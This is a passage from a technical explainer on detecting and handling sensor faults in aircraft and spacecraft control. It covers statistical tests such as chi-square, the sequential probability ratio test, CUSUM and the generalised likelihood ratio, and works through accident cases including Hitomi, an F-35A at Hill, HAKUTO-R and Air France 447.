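Some airliners also calculate a backup airspeed. The Boeing 787, for example, can derive one from angle of attack and inertial measurements, and Airbus has used angle of attack to show pilots a safe speed range when the normal airspeed is unreliable. The principle is that the wing must produce enough lift to support the aircraft:

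airspeed = √(2 × load factor × weight / (air density × wing area × lift coefficient))

The load factor is the lift divided by the weight, and comes from the accelerometers. The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack. The formula therefore does not use pitot tube measurements. With sea-level density, it gives approximately the speed that an airspeed indicator should show at any altitude.

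For example, an aircraft might weigh 60 tonnes and have a wing area of 122 square metres and a lift coefficient of 0.2 plus 0.1 for each degree of angle of attack. At 3 degrees, the formula gives an airspeed of 126 metres per second. If the vane reads 1 degree too high, the result drops to 115, an error of almost 9%. At 12 degrees, the true speed is 75 metres per second, and the same vane error changes the result by only about 3%. Calculated airspeed is therefore most accurate in slow flight, provided the wing hasn't begun to stall.

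The calculated airspeed is only as independent of the pitot tubes as the vanes are. If the vanes froze at 3 degrees while the true angle of attack rose to 12, as in the earlier example, the calculated airspeed would stay at 126 metres per second while the aircraft slowed to 75. A working pitot system would give a different airspeed, but the difference alone would not show whether the vanes or the pitot tubes had iced up. Pitch and vertical speed could show which had failed, unless the air was rising or sinking strongly.

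Conversely, an angle of attack calculated from airspeed can be wrong if the airspeed is wrong. The synthetic angle of attack on Boeing's 737-10 may have this weakness, depending on which parameters it uses. If a computer uses the vanes to replace a lost airspeed, it must not then use that airspeed to confirm the vanes, because the check would be circular.

### Why wider use has been slow

Zolghadri counted around 4,000 papers on fault detection and diagnosis across all fields of engineering in the decade before 2012, but knew of very few modern model-based methods on aircraft or spacecraft in service. One reason is that the existing methods work well. Engineers understand voting and fixed limits, regulators have procedures for approving them, and a simple range check on a control surface can detect the faults it was designed for without false alarms. A new method has to be enough of an improvement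 to justify replacing them.

Certification adds to the cost. If a fault-tolerant design alters the existing control law, the manufacturer may have to repeat a long test programme, even for flights with no fault. A detector that only observes avoids this problem because it can't destabilise the aircraft, but it loses that advantage if its output can switch off a sensor. Universities usually stop at laboratory studies and detailed simulations, industry prefers to take over at the prototype stage, and few organisations pay for the tests in between.

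Supporters of analytical redundancy originally hoped it would replace hardware. Deckert suggested that aircraft could carry one fewer sensor of each type, which would save on purchase, spare parts and maintenance. Zolghadri considers this argument misleading for aerospace vehicles and thinks models should supplement physical redundancy. The F-8 results support his view. The model worked because there were two real sensors to compare, and it worked less well when two other sensors shared an error.

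The case for replacing backup hardware with software is stronger on small drones, which have little room for spare parts. Venkataraman and Seiler cite an analysis that put the failure rate of their test drone at 0.022 per flight hour, or about one failure every 45 hours, compared with a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours for commercial aircraft. They still added hardware by splitting the rudder, because software could identify a jammed one-piece rudder but the drone would have had no other rudder to steer with.

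## Deciding that a discrepancy is a fault, and catching slow drift

Noise and small modelling errors keep a residual from ever being exactly zero, so the computer needs a rule for when it is too large to be harmless. The chi-square test divides the square of the residual r by S, the variance that r has when everything works:

d = r² / S

Suppose a vane differs from its predicted angle by 1.2 degrees, and the variance is 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees). Then d is 1.2² / 0.16 = 9. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a healthy vane scores above 6.63 in only 1% of tests, so a score of 9 fails at the 1% level. For several residuals at once, the computer calculates νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the list of residuals and S is their covariance matrix. The 1% threshold rises with the number of residuals, reaching 11.34 for three.

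A 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when the computer tests a vane often. At 50 tests a second, the computer runs 180,000 an hour, and a healthy vane fails about 1,800 of them.

Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the test much less sensitive. To get only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the threshold has to be about 34, which corresponds to a residual of 2.3 degrees. The original test detects a steady error of 1.2 degrees within a sample or two. With the higher threshold, detecting the same error takes nearly nine seconds on average, and detecting a steady error of 0.2 degrees takes more than 100 hours.

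This calculation also assumes that noise follows the normal distribution out to almost six standard deviations, where real noise often produces more large values than the formula predicts. The thesis *Sensory redundancy management* therefore derived thresholds from sensor recordings made on flights of an experimental F-16. Hu and Seiler used flight data to check the theoretical false-alarm probability of a model-based detector for a drone. As in the F-8 programme, such checks are difficult because they need so much flying.

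### Gathering evidence over time

A persistence counter gathers evidence crudely, because it treats a reading just over the threshold the same as an enormous one. A sequential test gives each reading a weight, the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ = ln(probability of the reading if there is a fault / probability if there is none)

Let z be the residual divided by its standard deviation, and suppose the fault would shift z by δ. For normal noise

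ℓ = δ(z − δ/2)

With δ = 0.5, a reading of z = 1 adds 0.375 to the evidence for a fault, and z = 0 subtracts 0.125.

In the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the computer adds up these weights and stops at one of two limits:

fault if the sum reaches ln((1 − β) / α)

no fault if the sum falls to ln(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and β is the accepted probability of a missed fault. If both are 1%, the limits are +4.6 and −4.6. A shift of half a standard deviation then takes about 36 readings on average to confirm. A test that fixes the number of readings in advance needs 87 for the same error rates.

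NASA's F-8 algorithm used a sequential test to decide which of two disagreeing sensors to reject. In *A method for comprehensive diagnosis of sensors of flight control system*, Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2010) applied a modified version to residuals from single sensors. They reported fast, robust diagnosis, though only in simulation.

Wald's test assumes that the fault is either present from the first reading or absent throughout. This was reasonable on the F-8, because the test began only when the two sensors disagreed. If a computer kept adding up the weights in normal flight, 100 healthy readings would bring the sum to about −12.5, and it would take another 100 readings after a new fault began just to bring the sum back to zero.

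The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. Dividing the weights by δ gives its usual form:

C(n) = max(0, C(n−1) + z(n) − k), with k = δ/2

Subtracting k pulls the sum C down while the sensor is healthy, and a shift larger than k pushes it up. The computer raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, works through an example with k = 0.25, the right value for a shift of half a standard deviation, and h = 5.597. A shift of slightly less than that size begins at the 11th reading:

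| Reading | z | C |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.57 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 3.40 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
| 13 | 2.90 | 6.79 |

The alarm comes at reading 13, although no single reading has reached three standard deviations. This run was lucky because the three shifted readings averaged 2.0. With these settings, detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 19 readings on average.

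This version finds only upward shifts. To find downward ones, the computer runs a second sum in the other direction, which doubles the false alarms if both sums use the same threshold.

### The price of fewer false alarms

The threshold in the example is far too low for an aircraft, because a healthy sensor would set off a false alarm every 200 readings, or every four seconds at 50 readings a second. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of readings before an alarm:

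N ≈ (exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

Used as it stands, the formula gives the time between false alarms. With k − δ in place of k, it gives the delay in detecting a shift of δ. For a shift of half a standard deviation and 50 readings a second, the results are:

| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 4 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
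| 8.6 | 20 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 18.9 | 1 hour | 1.4 seconds |
| 32.7 | 1,000 hours | 2.5 seconds |
| 46.5 | 1 million hours | 3.7 seconds |

Each extra 1.1 seconds of delay makes false alarms a thousand times rarer. The delay is well worth it for a navigation system, but an aircraft that is unstable without its controller may not be able to wait that long.

Every detection method faces some version of this trade. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains how he made it precise. He measured false alarms by the average time until one occurs on a healthy system. He measured delay by its average in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst moment after the worst possible run of readings. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the resulting limit. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest achievable delay in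 readings is approximately

ln(average number of readings to a false alarm) / D

where D measures how different healthy and faulty readings look. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2, so a fault half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The CUSUM reaches this limit if the designer knows the size of the shift and the noise is independent from one reading to the next.

Correlated noise can invalidate the calculation. In another of Bourazas's examples, a CUSUM that should raise a false alarm every 200 readings raises one every 38 if each deviation carries over half of the previous one. A gust or a modelling error produces this kind of correlation in a flight-control residual. The usual remedy is to model the correlation and apply the CUSUM to what remains.

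For large faults, a simple threshold test works as well as a CUSUM or better. The statistical software maker JMP compares a CUSUM tuned for a shift of one standard deviation with a threshold test that raises an alarm when a single reading exceeds three standard deviations. On average, the CUSUM detects a shift of half a standard deviation after 38 readings, and the threshold test after 155. For a shift of three standard deviations, the CUSUM takes 2.6 readings and the threshold test 2.0. Bourazas notes that engineers often run both.

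A designer who doesn't know how large the fault will be can use the generalised likelihood ratio. It tries every possible starting time and, for each one, the size of shift that best fits the readings since then. For a shift in z, the result is

G(n) = the largest value, over all m, of (sum of the last m readings)² / (2m)

Two readings that average 4 standard deviations give G = 8² / 4 = 16. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 128 readings to reach the same score. One test can therefore detect both faults, but the computer must redo the calculation for every starting time whenever a reading arrives. Xie and colleagues describe the common shortcut of considering only recent starting times. If the computer looks back only 50 readings and the threshold is 16, a steady shift of less than 0.8 standard deviations will usually go undetected.

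Gururajan, Fravolini and colleagues (2014) compared the two methods on airspeed faults that appeared suddenly, rose quickly or rose slowly. The CUSUM detected them slightly better on average, a finding they limit to their own data.

### Comparing two air-data systems

Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues calculated how a second sensor and a model compare on this trade-off in *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems Based on Analytically Redundant Linear Time-Invariant Dynamics*. Their example is an aircraft flying at 45 metres per second and climbing at an angle of half a degree. One system has two static ports and subtracts one altitude from the other. The second has a single static port, a pitot tube and a measurement of the flight-path angle. It calculates the climb rate from the airspeed and angle, adds it up over time to estimate altitude, and compares the result with the altitude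 from the static port. Both systems check 20 times a second for a difference of more than 9 metres.

| | Two static ports | One static port and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a test detects a fault that is present | 99.95% | 99.77% |
| Probability that a test gives a false alarm | 2.71% | 1.96% |
| Failed tests per hour with no fault | About 1,950 | About 1,410 |

In this example, the second port is slightly better than the model. At the thresholds used here, the model gives fewer false alarms but misses more faults. Raising the threshold for the two ports to about 9.5 metres would lower their false-alarm rate to the model's. They would still detect almost as many faults as before, because a failed port changes its altitude reading by about 28 metres.

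The pair of ports misses faults mainly when both have failed. Wheeler and colleagues assume that every static-port fault is the same size, so two faults cancel out and the residual returns to zero. They also assume that the ports fail independently. If ice could block both, the pair would miss more faults than calculated.

Neither system is ready for use, with more than 1,000 failed tests an hour. The study measures the probability of detecting a fault of any age, so it does not show how long a new fault goes unnoticed. Wheeler and colleagues also say they chose the parameter values with little justification. Their method does let designers calculate both kinds of error before anyone builds the system.

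Wheeler and colleagues' model-based system needs a washout filter because small errors in the calculated climb rate would otherwise add up without limit. They warn that the filter can hide a small bias.

### Why slow drift is hard to detect

Most of these tests look for a sudden change. The textbook *Detection of Abrupt Changes* defines an abrupt change as one that happens instantly or very quickly compared with the time between measurements. A drifting sensor may take minutes or months to become dangerous, and meanwhile an estimator that uses the sensor can follow the drift.

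Take the observer from the earlier vane example, which updates its angle of attack ten times a second and corrects it by a tenth of each residual (L = 0.1). If the true angle is constant and the vane drifts by 0.01 degrees per second, it moves by 0.001 degrees between readings. The residual settles where each correction matches this movement:

residual = drift per reading / L = 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 degrees

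After ten minutes, the vane reads 6 degrees too high and the observer's estimate is 5.99 degrees too high, so the residual is still 0.01 degrees. If the residual's normal standard deviation is 0.5 degrees, the chi-square score from the drift alone is 0.0004.

Gathering evidence over time hardly helps. Even if a designer knew the size of this residual and tuned a CUSUM to it, allowing one false alarm in 1,000 hours, Siegmund's formula gives an average detection delay of a little over an hour. By then the vane would be almost 40 degrees wrong.

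One remedy is to estimate the bias as an extra state. On a spacecraft with a gyro and a star tracker, the Kalman filter uses

angle(k+1) = angle(k) + (gyro rate − bias) × time step

bias(k+1) = bias(k) + a small random change

If the calculated angle moves steadily away from the star tracker's angle, the filter treats the difference as gyro bias and adjusts its bias estimate until the two angles agree. This works well when the measurements can separate bias from motion. However, the filter may treat another error, such as a star tracker fault, as gyro bias, and the computer will then subtract an error that the gyro does not have. Bias estimation can also hide a slowly failing gyro, because the residual returns to normal as the estimate grows. A separate limit on the estimated bias can reveal both problems, provided engineers know how large a real bias could be.

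An independent reference avoids the problem of the estimator following its own faulty input. For example, the computer can compare a vane's reading with an angle of attack calculated from lift without using the vane, so the 6-degree error appears in full. But the reference may be wrong, too coarse to reveal a small drift, or unavailable when needed, as when the Earth blocks a star tracker's view.

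Comparing over a long window removes most of the noise. If each comparison has a random error of 0.5 degrees, averaging ten minutes of readings, taken ten times a second, reduces it to 0.006 degrees, as long as the noise is independent. Averaging doesn't remove modelling errors, though. With the lift coefficients used earlier for calculated airspeed, a 5% error in the aircraft's weight looks like a vane bias of 0.25 degrees at a 3-degree angle of attack. A long window also slows detection. If the computer compares recent readings with older ones instead of with a model, a drift that began before the window becomes part of the baseline. Retraining a learned monitor on recent data can absorb a drift in the same way.

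Someone who falsifies a sensor's readings can exploit the same weaknesses by keeping the error small or gradual enough to stay under the threshold. Statistical tests for random faults assume that the error isn't chosen to evade them. Even a CUSUM usually fails to detect a constant offset smaller than k, and lowering k reduces the error that can stay hidden but leads to more false alarms or longer delays. The main defence is to compare the reading with independent physical references, because a falsifier would then have to alter several measurements consistently. A reference that shares the sensor's data connection or computer gives much less protection.

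### The loss of Hitomi

In March 2016, the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi began to rotate because its computer was correcting for a gyro bias that did not exist. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from JAXA, Japan's space agency, describes how this led to the satellite's destruction about five weeks after launch. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million.

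Hitomi found its attitude with gyros and a star tracker, and a Kalman filter estimated the gyro bias as an extra state. To save observing time, the designers gave the filter a high gain after each turn to a new target. This made the bias estimate jump briefly to a high value, until star tracker readings brought it back down. Similar jumps had happened on earlier turns without causing trouble.

On 26 March, Hitomi turned towards an active galaxy and was due to finish the turn at 3:22 a.m. Japanese time, nine minutes after its last contact with the control station. The Earth blocked the star tracker's view until about 4:00. At about 4:10 the tracker locked on to the stars and the filter reset, which raised the bias estimate. The tracker then seems to have lost its lock almost immediately, and without its readings the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour, when the true bias was about 0.3.

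The computer subtracted the estimate from the gyro's reading:

calculated rate = 0 − 21.7 = −21.7 degrees per hour

To stop this imaginary rotation, the computer used its reaction wheels, heavy spinning wheels that turn the satellite when they change speed. The satellite began to turn in the opposite direction at about 21.7 degrees per hour (ignoring the small real bias), which brought the calculated rate to zero.

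By about 4:14 the star tracker was working again, and its readings could have exposed the error. But the software rejected any reading that differed from the calculated attitude by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the difference passes 1 degree in less than three minutes, so the software rejected the correct readings and kept rejecting them as the difference grew.

The designers chose this rule because the star tracker occasionally gave bad readings, while the gyros were accurate enough to manage without it for a time. Still, 1 degree is about 400 times the tracker's stated accuracy of 8.8 arcseconds. The rule detected a real discrepancy but always attributed it to the tracker. Checking how the discrepancy grew could have corrected this, since an occasional bad reading disappears, whereas a wrong gyro bias makes the discrepancy increase steadily.

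Hitomi also had a Sun sensor, but the computer did not use it to check the attitude. The sensor measured angles accurately only within 20 degrees, and normal observations could put the Sun up to 30 degrees off. The project feared that using the sensor would interrupt observations unnecessarily, so the computer checked the direction of the Sun using its own calculated attitude. That attitude was wrong, but the check still passed. A steady rotation since 4:10 would have turned the satellite about 124 degrees by the last contact, which began at 9:52. JAXA gives the angle to the Sun at that contact as about 123 degrees.

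Ground stations in Spain and Australia had received telemetry three times that morning, with signs of the problem that included abnormal temperatures and, at two of the contacts, low power. Designers had considered an automatic alarm for when the star tracker stopped updating the filter, but they left the monitoring to the ground team. JAXA found that nobody had explained the procedure well enough, and the team did not respond.

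Meanwhile, the wheels were accumulating angular momentum. Hitomi normally shed it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field with electromagnets, but this required a correct attitude. At the last contact, the wheels held 112 of the 120 newton-metre-seconds the design allowed. JAXA estimates that they reached the limit shortly after 10:06 and that the computer then switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. An operator had entered some thruster settings with the wrong sign in February, and nobody had tested them in the simulator, so the thrusters made the satellite spin faster. JAXA calculates that the solar panels could withstand about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times the original false rotation. The panels and an extended boom probably broke off at around 10:37.

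The evidence is strongest for the middle of this sequence, where telemetry showed the high bias estimate, the rejected star-tracker readings and the rising momentum. No telemetry covers either the moment when the estimate stuck or the final spin, so JAXA reconstructed both partly by simulation. Its account of the star tracker losing its lock is plausible, because the satellite's two trackers had shown similar problems 19 times since launch. Engineers had planned to adjust the trackers' settings after 26 March.

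JAXA recommended that future satellites not reject a star tracker for long periods while relying on a calculated attitude. When the tracker is unavailable, the computer should check the attitude against an independent measurement, such as a Sun sensor or the power from the solar panels.

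## What the controller does after it rejects a sensor

When a controller rejects a sensor, it loses a measurement that its control law needs. In rough order of severity, it can then hold the last good value, switch to another source, continue on a calculated value, change to a fallback control law, or hand over to the pilot. Hitomi's computer took the third option, relying on a calculated attitude for almost six hours after it rejected its star tracker. Each response depends on different assumptions, and some are safe for less than a second.

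### Holding the last value

The quickest response is to keep using the last reading that passed the checks. This assumes that the true value stays close to it, so

safe time = tolerable error / fastest likely rate of change

If a control law tolerates an airspeed error of 10 metres per second, and the aircraft's airspeed changes by at most 1 metre per second each second, a held airspeed value can be used for ten seconds. If the angle of attack can change by 5 degrees per second and the tolerance is 2 degrees, a held value can be used for only 0.4 seconds.

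For a damper, holding the last value can be worse than having no damper. Suppose the gyro in the earlier pitch-damper example fails while the nose is rising at 4 degrees per second, and the computer holds that reading. The elevator then stays at 2 degrees. It stops the rotation after about 0.7 seconds but keeps pushing the nose down. After 1.1 seconds, the aircraft is rotating faster than it would with the damper switched off, and it settles into a nose-down rotation of 4 degrees per second. Replacing the lost reading with zero would be better, because that returns the elevator to neutral and lets the rotation die away by itself.

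A controller can also hold its last command. The Airbus A330 does this with its engines, according to the BEA's final report on Air France flight 447. When the automatic thrust control disconnects because too few air-data sources are valid, the thrust stays at its current value, and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot takes over. This works well in steady cruise, where the required thrust changes slowly, but not if the aircraft starts to climb.

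### Switching to another source

A second sensor can replace the first for hours if it works and doesn't share the fault. AeroInside's *British Airways B744 near London on Jun 9th 2019* (2020) describes a Boeing 747 that had unreliable airspeed readings and a stick-shaker warning. The centre air-data computer took over from the right one, and the aircraft made five more flights before engineers fully fixed the problem. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch considered this safe, with some operating restrictions. After such a switch, however, the next fault is harder to isolate.

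The switch itself can also cause trouble. If the backup reads 3 degrees lower than the primary source, an abrupt change makes the control surfaces jump. Designers can avoid this by adding a correction that fades over a few seconds:

output = new source + correction

When the controller switches to a new source, it adds a correction equal to the old output minus the new source's reading, so the output doesn't jump. This method assumes the correction has time to fade before the next switch.

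### The F-35A at Hill

Repeated switching caused the loss of an F-35A at Hill Air Force Base in Utah on 19 October 2022, a little over two years before the crash at Eielson. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023), the fighter's control law relies on an onboard model of its aerodynamics. The model predicts how strongly each control surface will act at the current speed, altitude, angle of attack and sideslip. An air-data program supplies those values, using a probe and a set of flush pressure ports on each side of the aircraft.

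The aircraft was the third of four coming in to land. It was 3,000 to 4,000 feet behind the one ahead, although the base's rules required 9,000 feet in that day's light wind, and it flew into the other jet's wake:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:08:27 | The aircraft enters the wake |
| 18:08:29 | A caution tells the pilot that the air data is degraded |
| 18:08:30 | The aircraft leaves the wake, and the pilot selects full afterburner to abandon the landing |
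| 18:08:33 | The left wing drops sharply |
| 18:08:34 | The aircraft departs from controlled flight |
| 18:08:36 | The pilot ejects about 200 feet above the ground |

In the disturbed air, the program excluded the left probe. The right probe's readings then went outside their limits and came back several times within three seconds. The program switched to its backup source whenever they went out and returned to the probe whenever they came back. At every switch it added a smoothing value, called a "sump", to the onboard model. After a single switch, a sump normally fades over four seconds, but here the next one arrived before the last had faded, and they added together. The calculated angle of attack ended up more than 40 degrees from the true one, so the control law moved the surfaces by the wrong amounts.

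The Air Force doesn't give the formula or the size of each sump, but the ordinary smoothing method above can fail in the same way. If a probe steadily reads 10 degrees above the backup, switching away adds 10 degrees and switching back subtracts 10, so the corrections nearly cancel. In turbulence, however, the probe might read 10 degrees above the backup when it drops out and 10 degrees below when it returns. Both switches then add 10 degrees. With five switches half a second apart, and each correction fading evenly over four seconds, the total after the last switch is

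10 × (1 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 0.625 + 0.5) = 37.5 degrees

The evidence for the board's explanation is strong. The flight recorder survived, and its data show the calculated and true angles separating. The board also reproduced the exclusions in the base's simulator, which isn't an exact copy of the aircraft. The simulated aircraft went out of control every time, even without wake turbulence. The sensors had worked as designed, measuring real pressures in air that did not represent the aircraft's overall motion. Excluding them briefly was therefore reasonable, but switching back and forth caused the loss of control.

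The board named the pilot's spacing as a contributing factor. A wingman had heard on the weather broadcast that the larger spacing was in effect but did not pass this on. But the spacing rule was meant to keep wakes from rolling aircraft near the ground, and nobody expected a wake to disable the air data. Most of the F-35 pilots the board interviewed regularly flew through wakes. This aircraft had passed through disturbed air 41 seconds before the encounter that led to the crash, without any noticeable effect.

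The accident was the first known case of its kind in over 600,000 flight hours. Going that long without such an accident is still statistically compatible with an average rate of one every 200,000 hours.

### Continuing on a calculated value

A value calculated from the current readings of other sensors, such as the substitute pressures in the PW2037 engine, can remain usable for a whole flight, but a value that the computer carries forward from old readings gets less accurate over time. If an accelerometer has a bias of 0.01 m/s², an altitude calculated from it is wrong by 18 metres after a minute and by 65 kilometres after an hour.

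The calculation must also avoid any input that depends on the rejected sensor. The BEA gives an example of how far one blocked pitot tube can spread its error on an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 into a 30-knot headwind:

| Quantity | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | About 34,700 feet |
| Air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
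| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

None of these values is a safe substitute for the lost airspeed. They could still help expose the fault, since real wind doesn't change by 279 knots in a few seconds.

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, on 26 April 2023 after the software rejected a correct altitude reading and continued the descent using a calculated altitude. According to ispace (2023), the lander crossed the rim of a crater near the end of its descent, and the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres. The sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. jatan.space's *Moon Monday #129* identifies the crater as Atlas and the sensor as a laser rangefinder.

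The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude readings from then on. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* explains that the software instead calculated the altitude from the value it expected at that point in the mission. At the planned landing time, the calculated altitude was zero, but the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. It was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned for touchdown. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. A fall from 5 kilometres in lunar gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 metres per second.

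HAKUTO-R's software raised a false alarm about a working sensor and left the engines running too long. The opposite error, a missed sensor fault, probably stopped Mars Polar Lander's engines too early. HAKUTO-R's filter was meant to keep the lander stable if the altitude sensor failed. But ispace had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The filter's limit on believable changes was therefore too tight for that terrain.

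ispace calls this the most likely explanation, and the flight data supports it well. The company's account leaves one gap, because a 3-kilometre cliff doesn't by itself produce a 5-kilometre error. The other 2 kilometres could have come from an error that existed before the rim or from one that grew after it.

A single jump of 3 kilometres could come from a cliff or a broken sensor, but the readings that follow usually differ. After a cliff, they keep falling in step with the lander's descent, while a broken sensor's readings would match the descent only by luck. The software could also have checked whether the lander was still descending several seconds after its calculated altitude reached zero, in which case the calculation must be wrong.

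### Fallback control laws

A controller can switch to a control law that doesn't need the lost measurement instead of replacing that measurement. This assumes that the remaining sensors work and that the pilot can manage the aircraft with less help from the controller. If both are true, the controller can use the fallback law for the rest of the flight.

One way to do without airspeed is to stop adjusting the gain for it. Because a control surface's force grows with the square of airspeed, a fixed gain that suits 126 metres per second produces only about 35% of the intended effect at 75. The aircraft feels sluggish when it is slow, but this is usually better than a gain based on a false speed. (Engineers can back up a learned controller with a simple one in much the same way.)

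The A330 has a series of such laws:

- In normal law, moving the sidestick forwards or backwards commands a load factor, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. The computers limit pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack, so the pilot can't stall the aircraft even by holding the stick fully back.
- In alternate law, the stick still commands a load factor, but there are fewer protections, and the one against a high angle of attack is gone. In one version, called alternate 2, sideways movements of the stick control the surfaces directly.
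- In direct law, the stick controls all the surfaces directly, without protections.

The computers use the median of three airspeeds, as described earlier. If they have already excluded one and the other two disagree, they reject both and switch to alternate 2. They also do this if the selected airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check is useful when ice blocks several tubes at once, because the median then falls too. A real loss of 30 knots in a second would need a deceleration of about 1.6 g or a violent change of wind.

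The change in control law can remove automatic functions as well as the faulty measurement. On the XL Airways flight, direct law stopped the automatic trimming and left the stabiliser fully nose-up. A crew therefore has to learn which readings to distrust and, at the same time, which jobs the aircraft no longer does for them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings in cruise at 35,000 feet, probably because ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight controls changed to alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system had reacted as its designers intended.

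The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the standby display recovered after about a minute. Until then, the crew had to fly without an airspeed reading. The aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose 2.5 degrees up, so keeping roughly that attitude and thrust would very probably have been enough. Instead, the pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds and made large roll inputs. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, its actual speed fell, and it stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

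Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but neither called for the procedure. At that altitude, the angle of attack in cruise is only about 1.5 degrees below the level that sets off the stall warning. The pilots had no display of the angle of attack.

A second rejection made the pilots' task harder. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the A330 treats its angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silences the stall warning. This rule prevents false warnings, because the vanes that measure angle of attack need enough airflow to work. But on flight 447, the warning stopped after 54 seconds because the stall had become so deep that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid again and the warning returned.

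AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says the BEA attributed the accident to a sequence that began with the inconsistent airspeeds and included inappropriate control inputs. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal overturned a 2023 acquittal and convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* reports that the court fined each company €225,000 and that both said they would appeal to France's highest court.

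The court treated the pilots' actions as part of a longer chain of causes. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026) reports that it faulted Airbus for underestimating how serious the speed-probe failures were and for not properly informing the airlines that used the probes. The two accounts are compatible, because a crew can mishandle a handover that the manufacturer and airline should have prepared them for better.

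### British Airways 919

On 6 July 2026, an air-data unit failed on a British Airways A320 from Düsseldorf as it approached London Heathrow. BEA's *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways* relays the AAIB's preliminary account, and much about the incident is still unknown. The failure set off a stall warning, and the crew flew in alternate law and declared a PAN, an urgency call one step below a mayday. Another stall warning followed at 3,000 feet, with a "possible aggressive recovery", and the crew upgraded the call to a mayday before landing safely.

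IBTimes UK's *British Airways Jet Issues Emergency Mayday Over London After Mid-Air Stall Warnings* adds that the second warning came during a second approach and that the aircraft descended to about 2,200 feet in the recovery. The AAIB classified the event as a serious loss-of-control incident. It has not said that the aircraft stalled or that a pilot made a mistake, although some press reports claimed both. The AAIB did not feature a report on the flight with its November 2026 bulletin.

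The preliminary account doesn't explain why the aircraft left normal law after one of three units failed. With voting like the A330's, the other two should agree and the aircraft should stay in normal law. Either something else was wrong or the A320's logic differs in a way that mattered.

The warnings are easier to explain in principle. The A330's stall warning uses the highest valid angle of attack, so one sensor that reads too high can set it off. If the A320's works the same way, both warnings could have been false. But the crew couldn't safely assume this at 3,000 feet, because a real stall produces the same sound. They lost about 800 feet at most by treating the warnings as real, and they could have lost the aircraft if they had ignored a real stall.

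### Letting a sensor back in

A rejected sensor may recover, or may never have been faulty. HAKUTO-R's software permanently excluded its altitude sensor, while the F-35's software readmitted a probe as soon as its readings returned to their limits. Software can avoid both extremes by requiring a sensor to meet a stricter limit for a set time before readmission. For example, the earlier voter, which uses a 3-degree threshold for rejection, could wait to readmit a vane until it has stayed within 1 degree for ten seconds.

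In the earlier example of five switches, this rule would leave the controller on the backup after the first dropout. The only correction would be the initial 10 degrees, which would fade within four seconds. A limit on the total correction would also help guard against a mistake in the switching logic. The drawback of the delay is that a sensor with one brief glitch stays out of use for at least ten seconds, and the backup might fail during that time.

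The A330 resumes using a rejected source sooner for some functions than for others. The flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer, reappears about a second after two air-data units become valid again. The autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button, which prevents an intermittent sensor from repeatedly affecting control of the aircraft. The flight director can still mislead the pilot, because it returns in heading and vertical-speed modes and may not guide the aircraft back to its original cruising altitude.

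If the controller decides whether to readmit a good sensor by comparing it with a drifting estimate, the sensor looks worse the longer it stays out. A Kalman filter can allow for this by widening the limit on the disagreement it accepts as its estimate becomes less certain. Hitomi's false rotation rate was 21.7 degrees per hour, so a limit that widened faster than this would have kept accepting the star tracker. But after an hour, it would also have accepted a star-tracker reading that was wrong by more than 20 degrees.

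A wider limit would have helped HAKUTO-R only if it allowed for terrain. Accelerometer drift adds metres of uncertainty in a minute, while the cliff added 3 kilometres to the lander's height above the ground almost at once.

### Automatic recovery or handover

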